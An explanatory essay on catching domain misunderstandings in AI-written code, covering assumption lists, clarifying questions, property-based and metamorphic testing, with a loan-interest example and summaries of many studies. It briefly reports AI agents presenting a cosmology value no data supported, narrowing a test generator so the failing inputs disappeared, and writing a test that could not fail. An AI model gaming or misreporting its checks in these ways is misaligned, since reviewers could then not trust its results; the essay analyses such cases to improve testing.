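An assumption that comes from the request can still be false. In one task from *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026), an agent had to estimate two quantities from observations of exploding stars, one of them the rate at which the universe is expanding. Those observations cannot determine the expansion rate without an independent measure of distance. In all four completed runs the agent reported a value anyway, and that value reflected only the range of 50 to 90 that the agent had allowed at the start. To fill in the source column for the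 expansion rate, the agent would have had to name the data that determined it, and there were none.

In their main experiment, Rawat and Flek tested how an agent performs without the relevant document. The 14 tasks used CAMB, a program that cosmologists use to calculate properties of the radiation left over from the early universe. A small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, attempted each task ten times in each of three set-ups. The score was the accuracy of the program's settings multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve, or zero if there was no valid output. The model alone scored about 0, an agent built on it scored 0.15, and the same agent with access to CAMB's documentation scored 0.85. Without the documentation, about 47% of the agent's runs had mostly correct settings but produced a wrong curve with no error message.

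Part of this gain has little to do with the domain. The documentation also explains how to call CAMB, and the share of runs with valid output rose from 62% to 96%. A current model would probably need less help calling CAMB. On one task, the agent scored only 0.09 even with the documentation. In most runs it left out a setting that controls how CAMB scales its output, so the results were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The documentation did not prescribe a unit convention for that quantity. A list of assumptions would have shown the convention without a source, which is a good reason to ask someone.

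### Inputs that separate rival readings

People can argue about a convention for a long time without noticing that they disagree. They can settle it faster by looking at an input that gives a different answer under each reading. In the Moonwell case, the feed could be read as reporting dollars or ether. Its value of 1.12 gives a price of $1.12 under the first reading and about $2,200 under the second. Both prices pass the check that the price exceeds zero, and the readings would agree only if one ether cost exactly one dollar. For the loan, an end date of 1 March 2025 gives 193.97 under one rule and 200.00 under the other.

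When the difference between readings is harder to work out by hand, one can write a program for each reading and run them on the same inputs. Fang and colleagues automated this. For each possible question, an AI model proposes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and generates at least seven inputs that are valid under both. An output counts for an answer only if at least two of its three programs agree on it, so that an error in one program isn't mistaken for a difference in meaning. The method keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

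Failing to find an input on which two assumptions give different results is weak evidence that the choice between them doesn't matter. For example, interest code might assume that every year has 365 days, or that leap years have 366. The two rules agree on every period within 2025, 2026 and 2027, so someone who tested seven loans from those years would find no difference.

An older method looks for disagreement without proposing rival answers. In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) had a model write several programs for the same request and ask the user a question only if the programs' outputs differed. This fails if the model misreads the request the same way every time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly failed a task without noticing, its wrong patches were nearly identical from run to run, and that different models tended to fail on the same tasks.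 If every sampled loan function uses 30E/360, they all return 200.00 and the request appears clear. Proposing rival answers first avoids this, provided the model can think of the right one.

Models often fail to ask the clarifying questions that a task requires. Fang and colleagues compared their own questioning method with ClarifyGPT on 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming tasks, with at most five questions per task. Averaged over four models, their method asked 38% of the questions that the benchmark lists as necessary, while ClarifyGPT asked 28%. Of the questions their method asked, 45% matched a necessary one, compared with 17% for ClarifyGPT.

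### Putting the input to someone who knows

How programmers are asked about a program's intended behavior affects how well they identify correct code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 programmers and a method called TiCoder, which shows people tests before it shows them code. In each task, participants looked for the one correct program among five suggestions. When they saw only the programs, they succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged whether two tests with stated outputs were right, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers, they succeeded 84% of the time. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no tests.

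One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. People may have agreed with whatever they saw, although in another task everyone rejected both stated outputs, which were wrong. The study was small and used short exercises with the description in view, so it provides little evidence about people who must remember a loan agreement.

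Fakhoury and colleagues showed participants one output or none. With a separating input, a tool can show both outputs and ask, "For this loan, is the interest 193.97 or 200.00?" Someone who would have written 3 might reconsider on seeing 0 beside it, although the study did not test this.

TiCoder also ranks its tests and first shows the user the one that splits the candidate programs most evenly, because either answer will remove about half of them. This reduces the number of questions, but it is a poor way to find domain misunderstandings. If four of five loan functions use 30E/360, the test for 1 March ranks below any test that splits them two to three, and if all five use it, the test gets the lowest possible score. For an expert with little time, it seems better to start with the assumptions that have no source and would do the most harm if wrong.

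An input and its answer belong in the test suite only after somebody has confirmed the answer. The add-on by Fang and colleagues can save a test that passes on the agent's current program and fails on the alternative. For the loan function, that test would expect 200.00, and if it were saved before anyone had looked at the agreement, a corrected program would fail it.

### How much asking improves the code

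Estimates of the benefit vary widely. In the study by Mu and colleagues, answers from ten participants raised the share of problems GPT-4 solved from 70.96% to 80.80%. But the participants saw the problems' test cases while they answered, so the result shows that correct answers help, though it doesn't show that users can supply them. Fang and colleagues found much smaller gains with newer models. Compared with letting the model choose whether to ask, their method raised the share of correct programs from 56.10% to 57.32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 62.50% to 64.63% for GPT-5.5.

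The gains are far larger when the request leaves out more. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client only before it started work. The table shows the share of tasks on which the software passed every acceptance test.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
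|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, reached 67% when it could ask the client questions. Some of the gain probably comes from mundane details, because the tests expected particular ways of starting the software and particular output formats, and the agents had instructions to ask about these. The client was also unusually good because it was an AI model that had the complete requirements, and a second model checked its replies.

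Depending on the model, the agent still misdescribed 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. For another 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, it described the requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the tests, so a correct list of assumptions does not prove that the code follows it.

An agent also won't ask about a misunderstanding it hasn't detected. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning behind 813 failed programs from earlier models. They attributed 53.6% of the problems to the request, mainly unclear requirements and missing context, and 40.1% to the model's own reasoning, mainly misunderstandings. The agent's questions can help with problems in the request, but someone else has to read the list of assumptions to catch errors in the model's reasoning.

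### Can people list what they take for granted?

People asked to list assumptions from memory may leave out the ones that matter most, because nobody would think to write them down. A list that starts from the quantities in the program is less prone to this problem, because each quantity needs a unit and a source whether or not anyone doubts it. Probably nobody at Moonwell would have thought to write "one cbETH is not worth a dollar", but anyone who knew the token would have rejected a price of $1.12 on sight. The procedure relies on people recognizing a wrong value, which is easier than recalling an assumption.

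In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, some requirements were missing from the client's initial request and came up only later. On average, 69% of these emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. A list that everyone signs off before the work starts will miss some requirements, so it should stay open to additions while the software is in use.

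The objection is strongest for domain cases that the program leaves out entirely. A list based on the quantities in the tritium program described earlier could have been correct in every row, but it would have had no row for the escaping gas.

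## Testing general rules on many generated inputs (property-based testing)

A list of assumptions contains rules as well as single values. A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input, such as "interest never falls as the end date moves later". In property-based testing, a computer generates many inputs and checks the rule on each, so nobody has to work out the expected answers.

The method became popular through QuickCheck, a Haskell tool that Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented. Hypothesis is the best-known version for Python, and *Designing Effective Property-Based Testing Frameworks* (Keles, 2026) reports that virtually every major language now has several such tools. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2026), tests based on QuickCheck found more than 200 faults in AUTOSAR Basic Software, which runs underneath the applications in many cars. More than 100 of these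 were inconsistencies in the written standard, so stating rules precisely enough for a computer to check can expose errors in documents as well as in code.

### How a property test works

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give a general form for properties, which in words is:

for all x, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x))

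Here x is an input, f is the program, pre is the precondition that makes an input valid, and P is the rule that links input and output. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so a generator draws a sample. In Hypothesis, a test of the loan function might look like this:

```
@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=364))
def test_each_day_costs_more(k):
    start = date(2025, 1, 1)
    end = start + timedelta(days=k)
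    next_day = end + timedelta(days=1)
    assert interest(10000, start, next_day) > interest(10000, start, end)
```

The first line is the generator, which picks a whole number k from 0 to 364. The test ends the loan k days after 1 January 2025. The last line is the property, which requires the interest to rise when the loan runs one day longer. The precondition that a loan cannot end before it starts needs no line of its own because k is never negative.

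Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If one fails, it shrinks that input by trying simpler ones and keeping any that still fail. With the agent's 30E/360 function, the first failing input might be k = 302 (30 October). Shrinking could reduce this to k = 29 (30 January), which anyone can check by hand. The function returns 96.67 for both 30 and 31 January because it counts day 31 as day 30. Under the agreement, the extra day costs 3.29.

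Preconditions are easy to get wrong. Suppose the generator also picks the principal, and the function rounds to whole cents. A loan of 10 earns about a third of a cent per day, so even a correct function would return the same amount on many consecutive days and fail the test. To avoid this false alarm, the test should compare unrounded amounts or require a principal of at least 30.42, so that each day adds a full cent.

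### What three properties reveal about the loan function

The table compares the strict-increase test above with tests of two other properties a tester might think of, and with the original suite's test for a whole year.

| Check | Calendar days over 365 (the agreement) | 30E/360 (the agent's function) | 12% compounded yearly | Calendar days over 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest never falls as the end date moves later | pass | pass | pass | pass |
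| Interest over two consecutive periods adds up to interest over both together | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Each later day costs strictly more | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The year 2025 costs 1,200 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The first property holds under all four rules, so it cannot tell them apart. The second, additivity, catches compounding. Compounded interest comes to 184.88 up to 1 March and 996.70 for the rest of the year, or 1,181.58 in total, compared with 1,200.00 for the whole year at once. But additivity cannot catch 30E/360. That rule and the correct one both give each date a fixed position N and subtract one position from the other, so for dates a, b and c:

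(N(b) − N(a)) + (N(c) − N(b)) = N(c) − N(a)

The middle date cancels out however the rule numbers the days.

Only the strict-increase property catches the agent's function. None of the three properties catches calendar days over 360, but the original example does, so it makes sense to keep the examples. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had a model write property-based and example-based tests for 16 faulty solutions to programming exercises. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13.

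A property can expose a wrong domain model only where that model and the right one give different results. The strict-increase property can do this because it assumes that the loan agreement charges interest for every extra day. If the contract used 30E/360, the 31st would add no interest, and the test would reject a correct function. Still, someone who has never heard of 30E/360 can propose this property, because it seems obvious that borrowing money for another day costs something. When the test fails, the lender can be asked whether a loan that runs to 31 January costs more than one that ends on the 30th.

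### Where properties come from

Testers tend to use a few recurring patterns, which differ in how much the author has to know about the domain.

| Pattern | Example | What the author must know |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Decoding an encoded record gives back the record | Almost nothing about the domain |
| Conservation | The shares of a split bill add up to the bill | What the program must not create or lose |
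| Bounds | A waiting time is never negative | Which values are possible |
| Order | A later end date never lowers the interest | Which way the output should move |
| Simpler definition | A scheduler's list of run times matches a short program based on its manual | The rule itself |

Round-trip tests are easy to write but catch few misunderstandings. A program that uses the same wrong factor to convert pounds to kilograms and back will pass. How much a bound catches depends on how tight it is. Moonwell checked that a price was above zero, and a price of $1.12 for cbETH passed. A rule that one cbETH must be worth between half an ether and two ether would have rejected that price, but its author would have needed to know what cbETH is.

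Checking a program against a simpler definition of correct behavior requires the most domain knowledge and can expose a wrong rule directly. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, "\*/2" in the day-of-week field means every second day, starting with Sunday. An AI agent wrote a 92-line model based on the manual and compared it with cronie's list of run times, which wrongly included a Monday. Such a test depends on its author reading the manual correctly.

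Current agents get properties mainly from documentation. In the same study, documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests the agent wrote, and source code stated it for 14%. Some documented rules are hard to test because the program's output does not show the behaviour they describe. For example, cronie does not report whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job. To find out, the agent wrote 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, before the line. If cronie then reported an error, it had read the line as a setting.

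### Reaching the inputs that fail

A correct property can't reveal a fault unless the generator produces an input that violates it. Of the 365 values of k in the loan test, only 7 expose the fault, one for each month with 31 days. If the generator picks k uniformly, 100 cases miss all 7 with probability (358/365)^100, or about 14%. About 240 cases would reduce that to 1%. These estimates are rough because Hypothesis does not sample quite uniformly.

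Trying all 365 days would be simpler here. That becomes impractical once the start date, principal and interest rate vary too, and then it is better to have the generator favor inputs likely to expose faults. If half of the cases put the later of the two compared dates on the last day of a month, a run of ten cases misses the fault only about 3% of the time. A programmer might include month ends out of habit, without suspecting the day count. However, programmers also sometimes limit generated dates to days 1 to 28 so that every date is valid in every month, and the strict-increase test would then never fail.

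This kind of mistake is common when AI agents write the tests. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. The libraries' own tests still passed, and ordinary random inputs almost never triggered the bugs. To find one, an agent had to identify a rule in the documentation and write a generator that produced inputs that triggered it. Nine models instructed to write property tests found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. In a sample of the missed bugs, 31% were missed because the agent had filtered out the inputs that would have triggered them, and another 31% because the generator's range did not include those inputs.

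Some models' results also depended heavily on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs when asked for property tests that covered the documented rules. When asked only for a test that fails, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39%. So an agent that reports testing a program and finding a bug may not have checked the other rules.

An agent may also narrow a generator after it has found a failure. In one session that Naziri and colleagues examined, the agent reported a fault in the machine-learning library PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that had revealed the fault. They recommend that agents record which inputs they exclude. A reviewer can check what the generator produces. Claessen and Hughes included a way to do this in QuickCheck. For the loan test, counting the generated end dates by day of the month would show whether the generator ever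 goes past the 28th.

### How often accepted programs fail a property test

*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) applied AI-written property tests, a method called X-PBT, to programs that had already passed their unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs to solve short exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed a property test. Among the MBPP+ programs that had also passed a larger test suite held back by the benchmark, 3.6% to 7.4% still failed. The researchers had different models write the tests and found that the rates were not a result of models judging their own code differently.

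These are rates of failed tests, and a program can fail because the property is wrong. In a manual audit, 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions, which people use to decide what counts as correct. We can't tell from this what share of the failures were faults in the AI-written programs, so the 2.8% to 15.3% is not their error rate. The exercises also need little domain knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about wrong accounting rules or wrong physics.

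### How many reported failures are genuine

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran a testing agent on 100 popular Python packages. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, read the code and documentation, proposed properties, ran the tests and decided which failures were bugs. It produced 984 bug reports at about $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn from the 80% that the model had scored highest. They judged 56% of these to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting.

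The reviewers often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the 56% depends partly on how they settled their differences. A better scoring system helped identify the valid reports, with 18 of the 21 that received full marks being valid.

Some false reports came from the agent misunderstanding the domain. It tested the date library dateutil on the seemingly safe rule that Easter falls on a Sunday. The library returned other weekdays for some years in the Julian calendar, and its maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ. In a later account, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

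Naziri and colleagues used the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including databases and compilers. They sampled 30 of the 627 distinct failures that the agent's tests produced and judged 9 (30%) to be genuine. The lower rate doesn't mean that the newer model is worse, because the 56% applies to reports that the agent had already accepted as bugs, whereas the 30% applies to failures from running the finished tests for longer.

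Filtering removed most of the false alarms. In a separate search for bugs, an AI model discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and the researchers then read each remaining one they planned to report. They filed 180 reports, of which developers confirmed 109 and rejected 3, with 68 still pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and other people had already reported 44. Nobody reviewed the failures that the model discarded, so some real bugs may have been among them.

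Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it contains a rule about what the result should be. This is encouraging for detecting domain misunderstandings, which seldom cause crashes.

### Properties taken from the code

An agent that derives its properties from the code can end up testing the code against itself. In the loan example, it might read the 30E/360 function and write the property "ending on the 31st costs the same as ending on the 30th". The code would satisfy this property in every month with a 31st, but the borrower would still pay the wrong amount.

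Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, address this by making the agent write its first properties from the specification before it can read the code. They compared this agent with one that saw only the code, on 25 applications that AI agents had built from written product requirements. An AI reviewer, which did not know which agent had written each test, grouped the failures into 169 candidate bugs. Both agents found 70 of them, the specification-first agent alone found 56, and the code-only agent alone found 43. The researchers checked 25 candidates by hand and agreed with the reviewer that they were valid.

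The two agents tended to find different kinds of bug. Most of the bugs that only the specification-first agent found involved calculations or changes in the application's state. For instance, one photo-sharing application was supposed to let users follow a public account immediately, but if a user had asked to follow the account while it was private, a new attempt after it became public stayed pending. About half of the bugs that only the code-only agent found involved badly formed input. For example, one shopping cart treated an empty quantity as 1.

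Without a specification, an agent may also repair the wrong part of a program. A chat application had two copies of a rule about who may remove a member, and only one copy allowed removal by someone of equal rank. Both agents noticed the conflict. The requirements allowed such removals, but the code-only agent proposed changing the correct copy to match the wrong one.

Starting from the specification helps only with rules that the specification contains. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured this for ordinary example tests on short functions. The test writer's tests caught all 30 faulty programs when it had a complete list of rules, but only 6 when the list left out the rules about invalid input. The loan request also leaves out rules, so an agent that starts from the specification would have to see the loan agreement too.

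### Wrong properties and weak ones

A tester can also invent a rule when the request leaves one out. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write property tests from a short request without the full specification. These tests caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs, but 2 of the 15 sets rejected a correct program. Both required the Roman numeral IIII to cause an error, although the specification forbade only invalid characters. Running each property on a trusted program would expose this kind of mistake, but new software often has no such program.

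Another remedy is to require a source for each property, as for each assumption in the list. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, and reviewers judged 19 of 20 sampled tests valid. The exception tested a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The function's documentation uses "<" to compare how fast expressions grow, and in that comparison all positive powers of x can count as equal. The system used this documentation as its source but misread "<" as ordinary "less than", so the test wrongly required x² to come before x³.

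A weak property is harder to notice than a wrong one, because a wrong property tends to produce a failure that someone can investigate, while a weak one passes. In one of the runs that Maaz and colleagues describe, the agent had put its whole test inside code that caught every error, so the test could not fail. The agent noticed this when it reviewed the passing test, and after it removed the error-catching code, the test found a bug.

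Most weak properties are less obvious. For example, a program that ignores its input and always returns 0, 1, 2 satisfies the property that a sorting program's output is in order. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore have a second AI agent try to write an incorrect program that satisfies the property. If it succeeds, the first agent must strengthen the property, for example by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. When the researchers removed this step, the share of small artificial faults that the tests caught fell by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points.

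There may be a trade-off between avoiding wrong properties and avoiding weak ones. An agent that asserts only what is certain to be true will raise few false alarms, but it may miss more faults. In the same study, all 20 sampled Claude Code tests were valid, but Claude Code's tests caught 71% of the artificial faults, compared with 77% to 78% for the researchers' system.

To find domain misunderstandings, it would be sensible to ask the second agent for rules that people really use rather than arbitrary wrong programs. If the loan tests checked only additivity and the 1,200 charge for 2025, the agent could offer 30E/360, and the tester could add the strict-increase property to rule it out. The agent could then offer a rule that divides by 366 in leap years, which passes all of these tests. The tester would need the loan agreement to see that this rule charges 3.29 too little for all of 2024.

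## Testing how outputs change when inputs change (metamorphic testing)

Even when people don't know what a program should return for a given input, they often know how changing the input should affect the output. For example, checking that a program has found the shortest route across a large road network would take about as much work as finding the route. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest routes from A to B and from B to A have the same length, so a program that returns two different lengths must be wrong about at least one of them.

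Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, turned this idea into a general method. Testers of numerical programs had already used identities such as sin(t) = sin(π − t) to check outputs, and Segura, Sánchez and colleagues trace the practice to work published before 1998. Chen and colleagues started from tests that had passed, which testers usually set aside, and used them to build new ones:

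1. Run the program on an input, called the source input.
2. Change that input in a chosen way to get a follow-up input.
3. Run the program on the follow-up input.
4. Check that the two outputs are related as they should be.

The rule that links the change in the input to the required change in the output is a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define it as a condition on at least two inputs and their outputs:

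R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Checking a property of the form P(x, f(x)), described in the previous section, takes only one run of the program. "Every step of the route follows an existing road" is an example. The loan tests that doubled the principal, added up consecutive periods, or ended the loan a day later were already metamorphic relations, because they compare two or more runs. The same tools can generate inputs for both kinds of rule. Metamorphic relations can also test programs whose right answer nobody knows, because the tester only has to know how two answers should compare.

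A second run can also expose a fault when the first answer is correct. Chen and colleagues describe a program that solves simultaneous equations. It returns the right solution for one set of three equations, which anyone can confirm by substitution. The order of the equations should make no difference, but when the tester swaps the second and third, the program reports that there is no solution. The fault is in how the program chooses which equation to work with next, and the original order does not trigger it.

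Metamorphic testing generally requires knowledge of the problem domain, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a tester who expects a route to be the same length in both directions, forgetting that one-way streets can make the return journey longer, would reject a correct route finder.

### Moving the loan in time

The loan agreement charges the same amount for every calendar day, so moving the start and end dates by the same number of days must leave the interest unchanged. The table applies this to a loan from 1 January to 1 February 2025, and also shows what happens if both dates move by one month instead.

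| Rule for counting interest | 1 Jan to 1 Feb | Both dates 31 days later (1 Feb to 4 Mar) | Both dates one month later (1 Feb to 1 Mar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days over 365 (the agreement) | 101.92 | 101.92 | 92.05 |
| 30E/360 (the agent's function) | 100.00 | 110.00 | 100.00 |
| Calendar days over 360 | 103.33 | 103.33 | 93.33 |

The agent's function charges 100.00 for one 31-day period and 110.00 for another. The tester can see that this is wrong without knowing the right amount, 101.92. Rounding to whole cents causes no false alarm here, because a correct function does the same calculation both times.

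Some moves miss the fault. Moving the loan by 59 days, so that it runs from 1 March to 1 April, gives 100.00 again. Of the 364 possible moves that keep the start date in 2025, 151 (41%) expose the fault, so ten moves chosen at random would all miss it about 0.5% of the time. A hundred random cases of the strict-increase test all miss it about 14% of the time.

The same relation catches two other errors from earlier sections. The function that swaps the lengths of April and May charges 105.21 when the loan dates move to 1 April through 2 May. The rule that divides by 366 in leap years charges 101.64 when the loan moves back to January 2024. A similar relation would have exposed the Moonwell error, since doubling the price of ether should have doubled the price of cbETH.

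The agent might instead write the relation itself, after reading its own code. Because every month has 30 days under 30E/360, it might write "moving both dates by one month does not change the interest". The wrong function passes this test, returning 100.00 both times, while a correct function fails it, returning 101.92 and 92.05. The relation still sounds reasonable, since many borrowers pay the same interest every month.

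Like a property, a relation therefore needs a source outside the code. The agreement supports the rule about moving by days, because it counts calendar days over a 365-day year, but nothing in it supports the rule about moving by months. A tester who has never seen the agreement can still notice that the two rules conflict, because together they would make 28 days cost as much as 31. The tester can then ask the lender whether a loan costs less in February than in January.

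### Testing optimisation models without knowing the best plan

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of this approach for AI-written work. An optimisation model consists of a goal, such as the lowest cost, and the constraints any plan must satisfy. A program called a solver then finds the best plan. If an AI system mistranslates a written description into such a model, the solver usually still returns a plausible number.

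Suppose a bakery needs at least 100 tonnes of flour. Supplier A can deliver up to 80 tonnes at $50 a tonne, and supplier B up to 120 tonnes at $60. The cheapest plan is to buy 80 tonnes from A and 20 from B, for $5,200. Li and Hai give each number in the description a role. Here 80 and 120 are capacities, 100 is a requirement, and 50 and 60 are costs. Their tests change these numbers, solve the model again and compare the results, without using the $5,200 answer.

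One test raises a capacity, which must never make the best plan more expensive, because every plan that was possible before is still possible. If A could deliver 100 tonnes, the cost would fall to $5,000. But if the AI system had written that the bakery must buy *at least* 80 tonnes from A, raising the 80 to 120 would increase the cost from $5,000 to $6,000, showing that the model had misread the capacity.

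Another test raises A's price until no sensible plan would use A. The cost must then equal the cost with purchases from A ruled out, $6,000. This must hold whenever a plan without A exists, because beyond some price even a small purchase from A costs more than it saves. If the AI system had left A's price out of the total, A's flour would count as free and the cost would be $1,200 at any price. Ruling out A would still give $6,000, and the mismatch would reveal the omission.

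A third test gives A's price and capacity to B, and B's to A. Only the names have changed, so the cost must stay at $5,200.

Li and Hai prove that every correct model passes each test whose preconditions hold, and they call such tests sound. If such a test fails, the model is therefore wrong, provided the roles are right. Barr and colleagues would call Li and Hai's soundness "completeness", because it concerns what an oracle accepts.

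Li and Hai tried the tests on 326 correct models built from expert annotations of word problems, and the tests flagged none of them. For comparison, they reimplemented an existing method that makes an extreme change to a number and flags the model if the best value moves by less than 5%. This method flagged 54.9% of the same correct models. It wrongly flags a correct model when the number it changes is a limit that the best solution doesn't reach. For example, doubling the size of a half-empty warehouse saves nothing, so a correct model will show no change. Li and Hai prove that no choice of threshold solves this problem without making the method useless.

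They then created 6,947 altered models, each with one planted error. The tests detected 56.1% of the errors of the five main kinds. The rates below are for those five kinds and three special cases.

| Planted error | Detected with a reference formulation | Detected without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
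| Cost or reward left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole goal multiplied by two | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extra constraint that never has any effect | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For 1,321 of the wrong models, the best value was correct for the numbers in the original description, so a test that compared it with an expected answer would have accepted all of them. Checking the metamorphic relations exposed 40.4% of these models.

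The results in the better column of the table require a reference formulation, which is a correct list of the problem's constraints that the tester already has. New problems rarely come with one. Without it, detection across all the planted errors fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and the tests never found a missing constraint. If the AI system leaves out the fact that A can deliver only 80 tonnes, its model contains no such limit for a test to change.

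The guarantee of no false alarms also depends on the roles being correct. In a more realistic trial, an AI model read the roles from the text, and the tests flagged 155 of 562 models that had given the right answer. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 with an AI model and checked part of that review by hand. They found that 36 of the flagged models did have a defect despite giving the right answer. The other 119 were faithful to the text and were flagged because the AI model had misread a role, for example by treating the amount used per unit as a capacity. Skipping tests whose assumed role conflicted with how the tested model used the number reduced the flags from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong models detected from 27.6% to 15.9%.

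On a smaller set, a majority vote of five judgments by an AI, DeepSeek-V4-flash, flagged 93.2% of the altered models, while the metamorphic relations flagged 47.7%. The vote also flagged 11.7% of the correct models, and its verdicts came without proof.

### Errors that pass every relation

Li and Hai prove that tests of this kind can't detect some errors, such as multiplying the whole goal by a constant. If the AI system recorded all the flour prices in cents and labelled them dollars, the model would report a cost of $520,000 but recommend the same purchases. Li and Hai call this harmless because the decision doesn't change, but it isn't harmless to someone who copies the cost into a budget.

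If the loan function divides calendar days by 360, it returns the correct interest multiplied by 365/360, so the borrower pays about 1.4% too much on every loan. Moving both dates doesn't expose this error, and neither did the properties in the previous section, so the tests still need at least one value that somebody has confirmed independently.

The tests also cannot detect an extra constraint that doesn't change the output for any test input. For example, the AI system might invent a rule that the bakery may buy at most 1,000 tonnes in total. The rule has no effect while the two suppliers can deliver only 200 tonnes between them. It causes trouble only if the business grows enough to buy more than 1,000 tonnes.

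The third blind spot is a consistent unit error in a single number. Suppose the model doubles A's price to $100 a tonne. It then buys everything from B for $6,000, which wastes $800. Raising A's price still never lowers the cost, and making A unaffordable still gives the same result as forbidding it. The model behaves exactly like a correct model of a supplier that charges twice as much, so no test that changes one number at a time can distinguish the two.

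Swapping the suppliers does expose the error. A now has B's price of $60, which the model doubles to $120, and B has A's price of $50 and capacity of 80 tonnes. The cost rises from $6,000 to $6,400, although it should have stayed the same because only the names changed. In the experiment with numbers ten times too large, nearly all the detections came from swaps like this. The method needs two comparable entities, so it wouldn't help a bakery with one supplier.

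The swap test also detects an error only if the model treats the two suppliers differently. An AI system that misunderstood the units would probably make the same mistake for both. If it doubled both capacities, the model would assign all 100 tonnes to A, which can deliver only 80, and would still pass all three tests described above, including the swap. The swap test is therefore better suited to finding isolated slips than misunderstandings.

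### Scientific programs

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* that most numerical simulators have no independent program or exact solution to compare with. But scientists often know how a result should scale. If heat flows by conduction along a metal bar whose ends stay at a fixed temperature, a bar twice as long takes four times as long to cool. A program that made the bar lose heat at a rate independent of its length would fail this test.

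A program with the wrong conductivity would pass this test, because the factor of four is the same for every material. This limitation is serious because Song and colleagues found that wrong coefficients were among the most common errors in AI-written simulations. To catch this error, the tester needs a measured cooling time or a trusted value for the conductivity.

Tests of numerical programs also need a tolerance, because rounding makes results that should be equal differ slightly. A test can miss an error if its tolerance depends on the output being tested. *ASCEND* (2026) describes a checker for a heat-flow program that accepted a run in which the program had silently switched from double to single precision, because the checker based its tolerance on the precision of the output. After its developers based the tolerance on the precision the task required, the checker rejected the run.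 That checker compared results with known solutions, but a metamorphic test could have the same flaw.

### How many relations are enough

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how close a few metamorphic relations come to finding as many faults as a full oracle. They gave students three hours of training and asked them to write relations for five Java programs, including one that packs items into knapsacks. They then made 4,733 copies of the programs, each with one small fault. Watching for crashes gave a lower limit on how many faults a tester could find, and comparing every output with that of the correct program gave an approximate upper limit.

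On average, three to six relations closed at least 90% of the gap between the two limits, depending on the program. Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap alone and 14 closed less than 10%. Relations that tested different aspects of a program generally worked better together than a random selection of the same size. The students' relations also exposed three faults that were already in the original programs.

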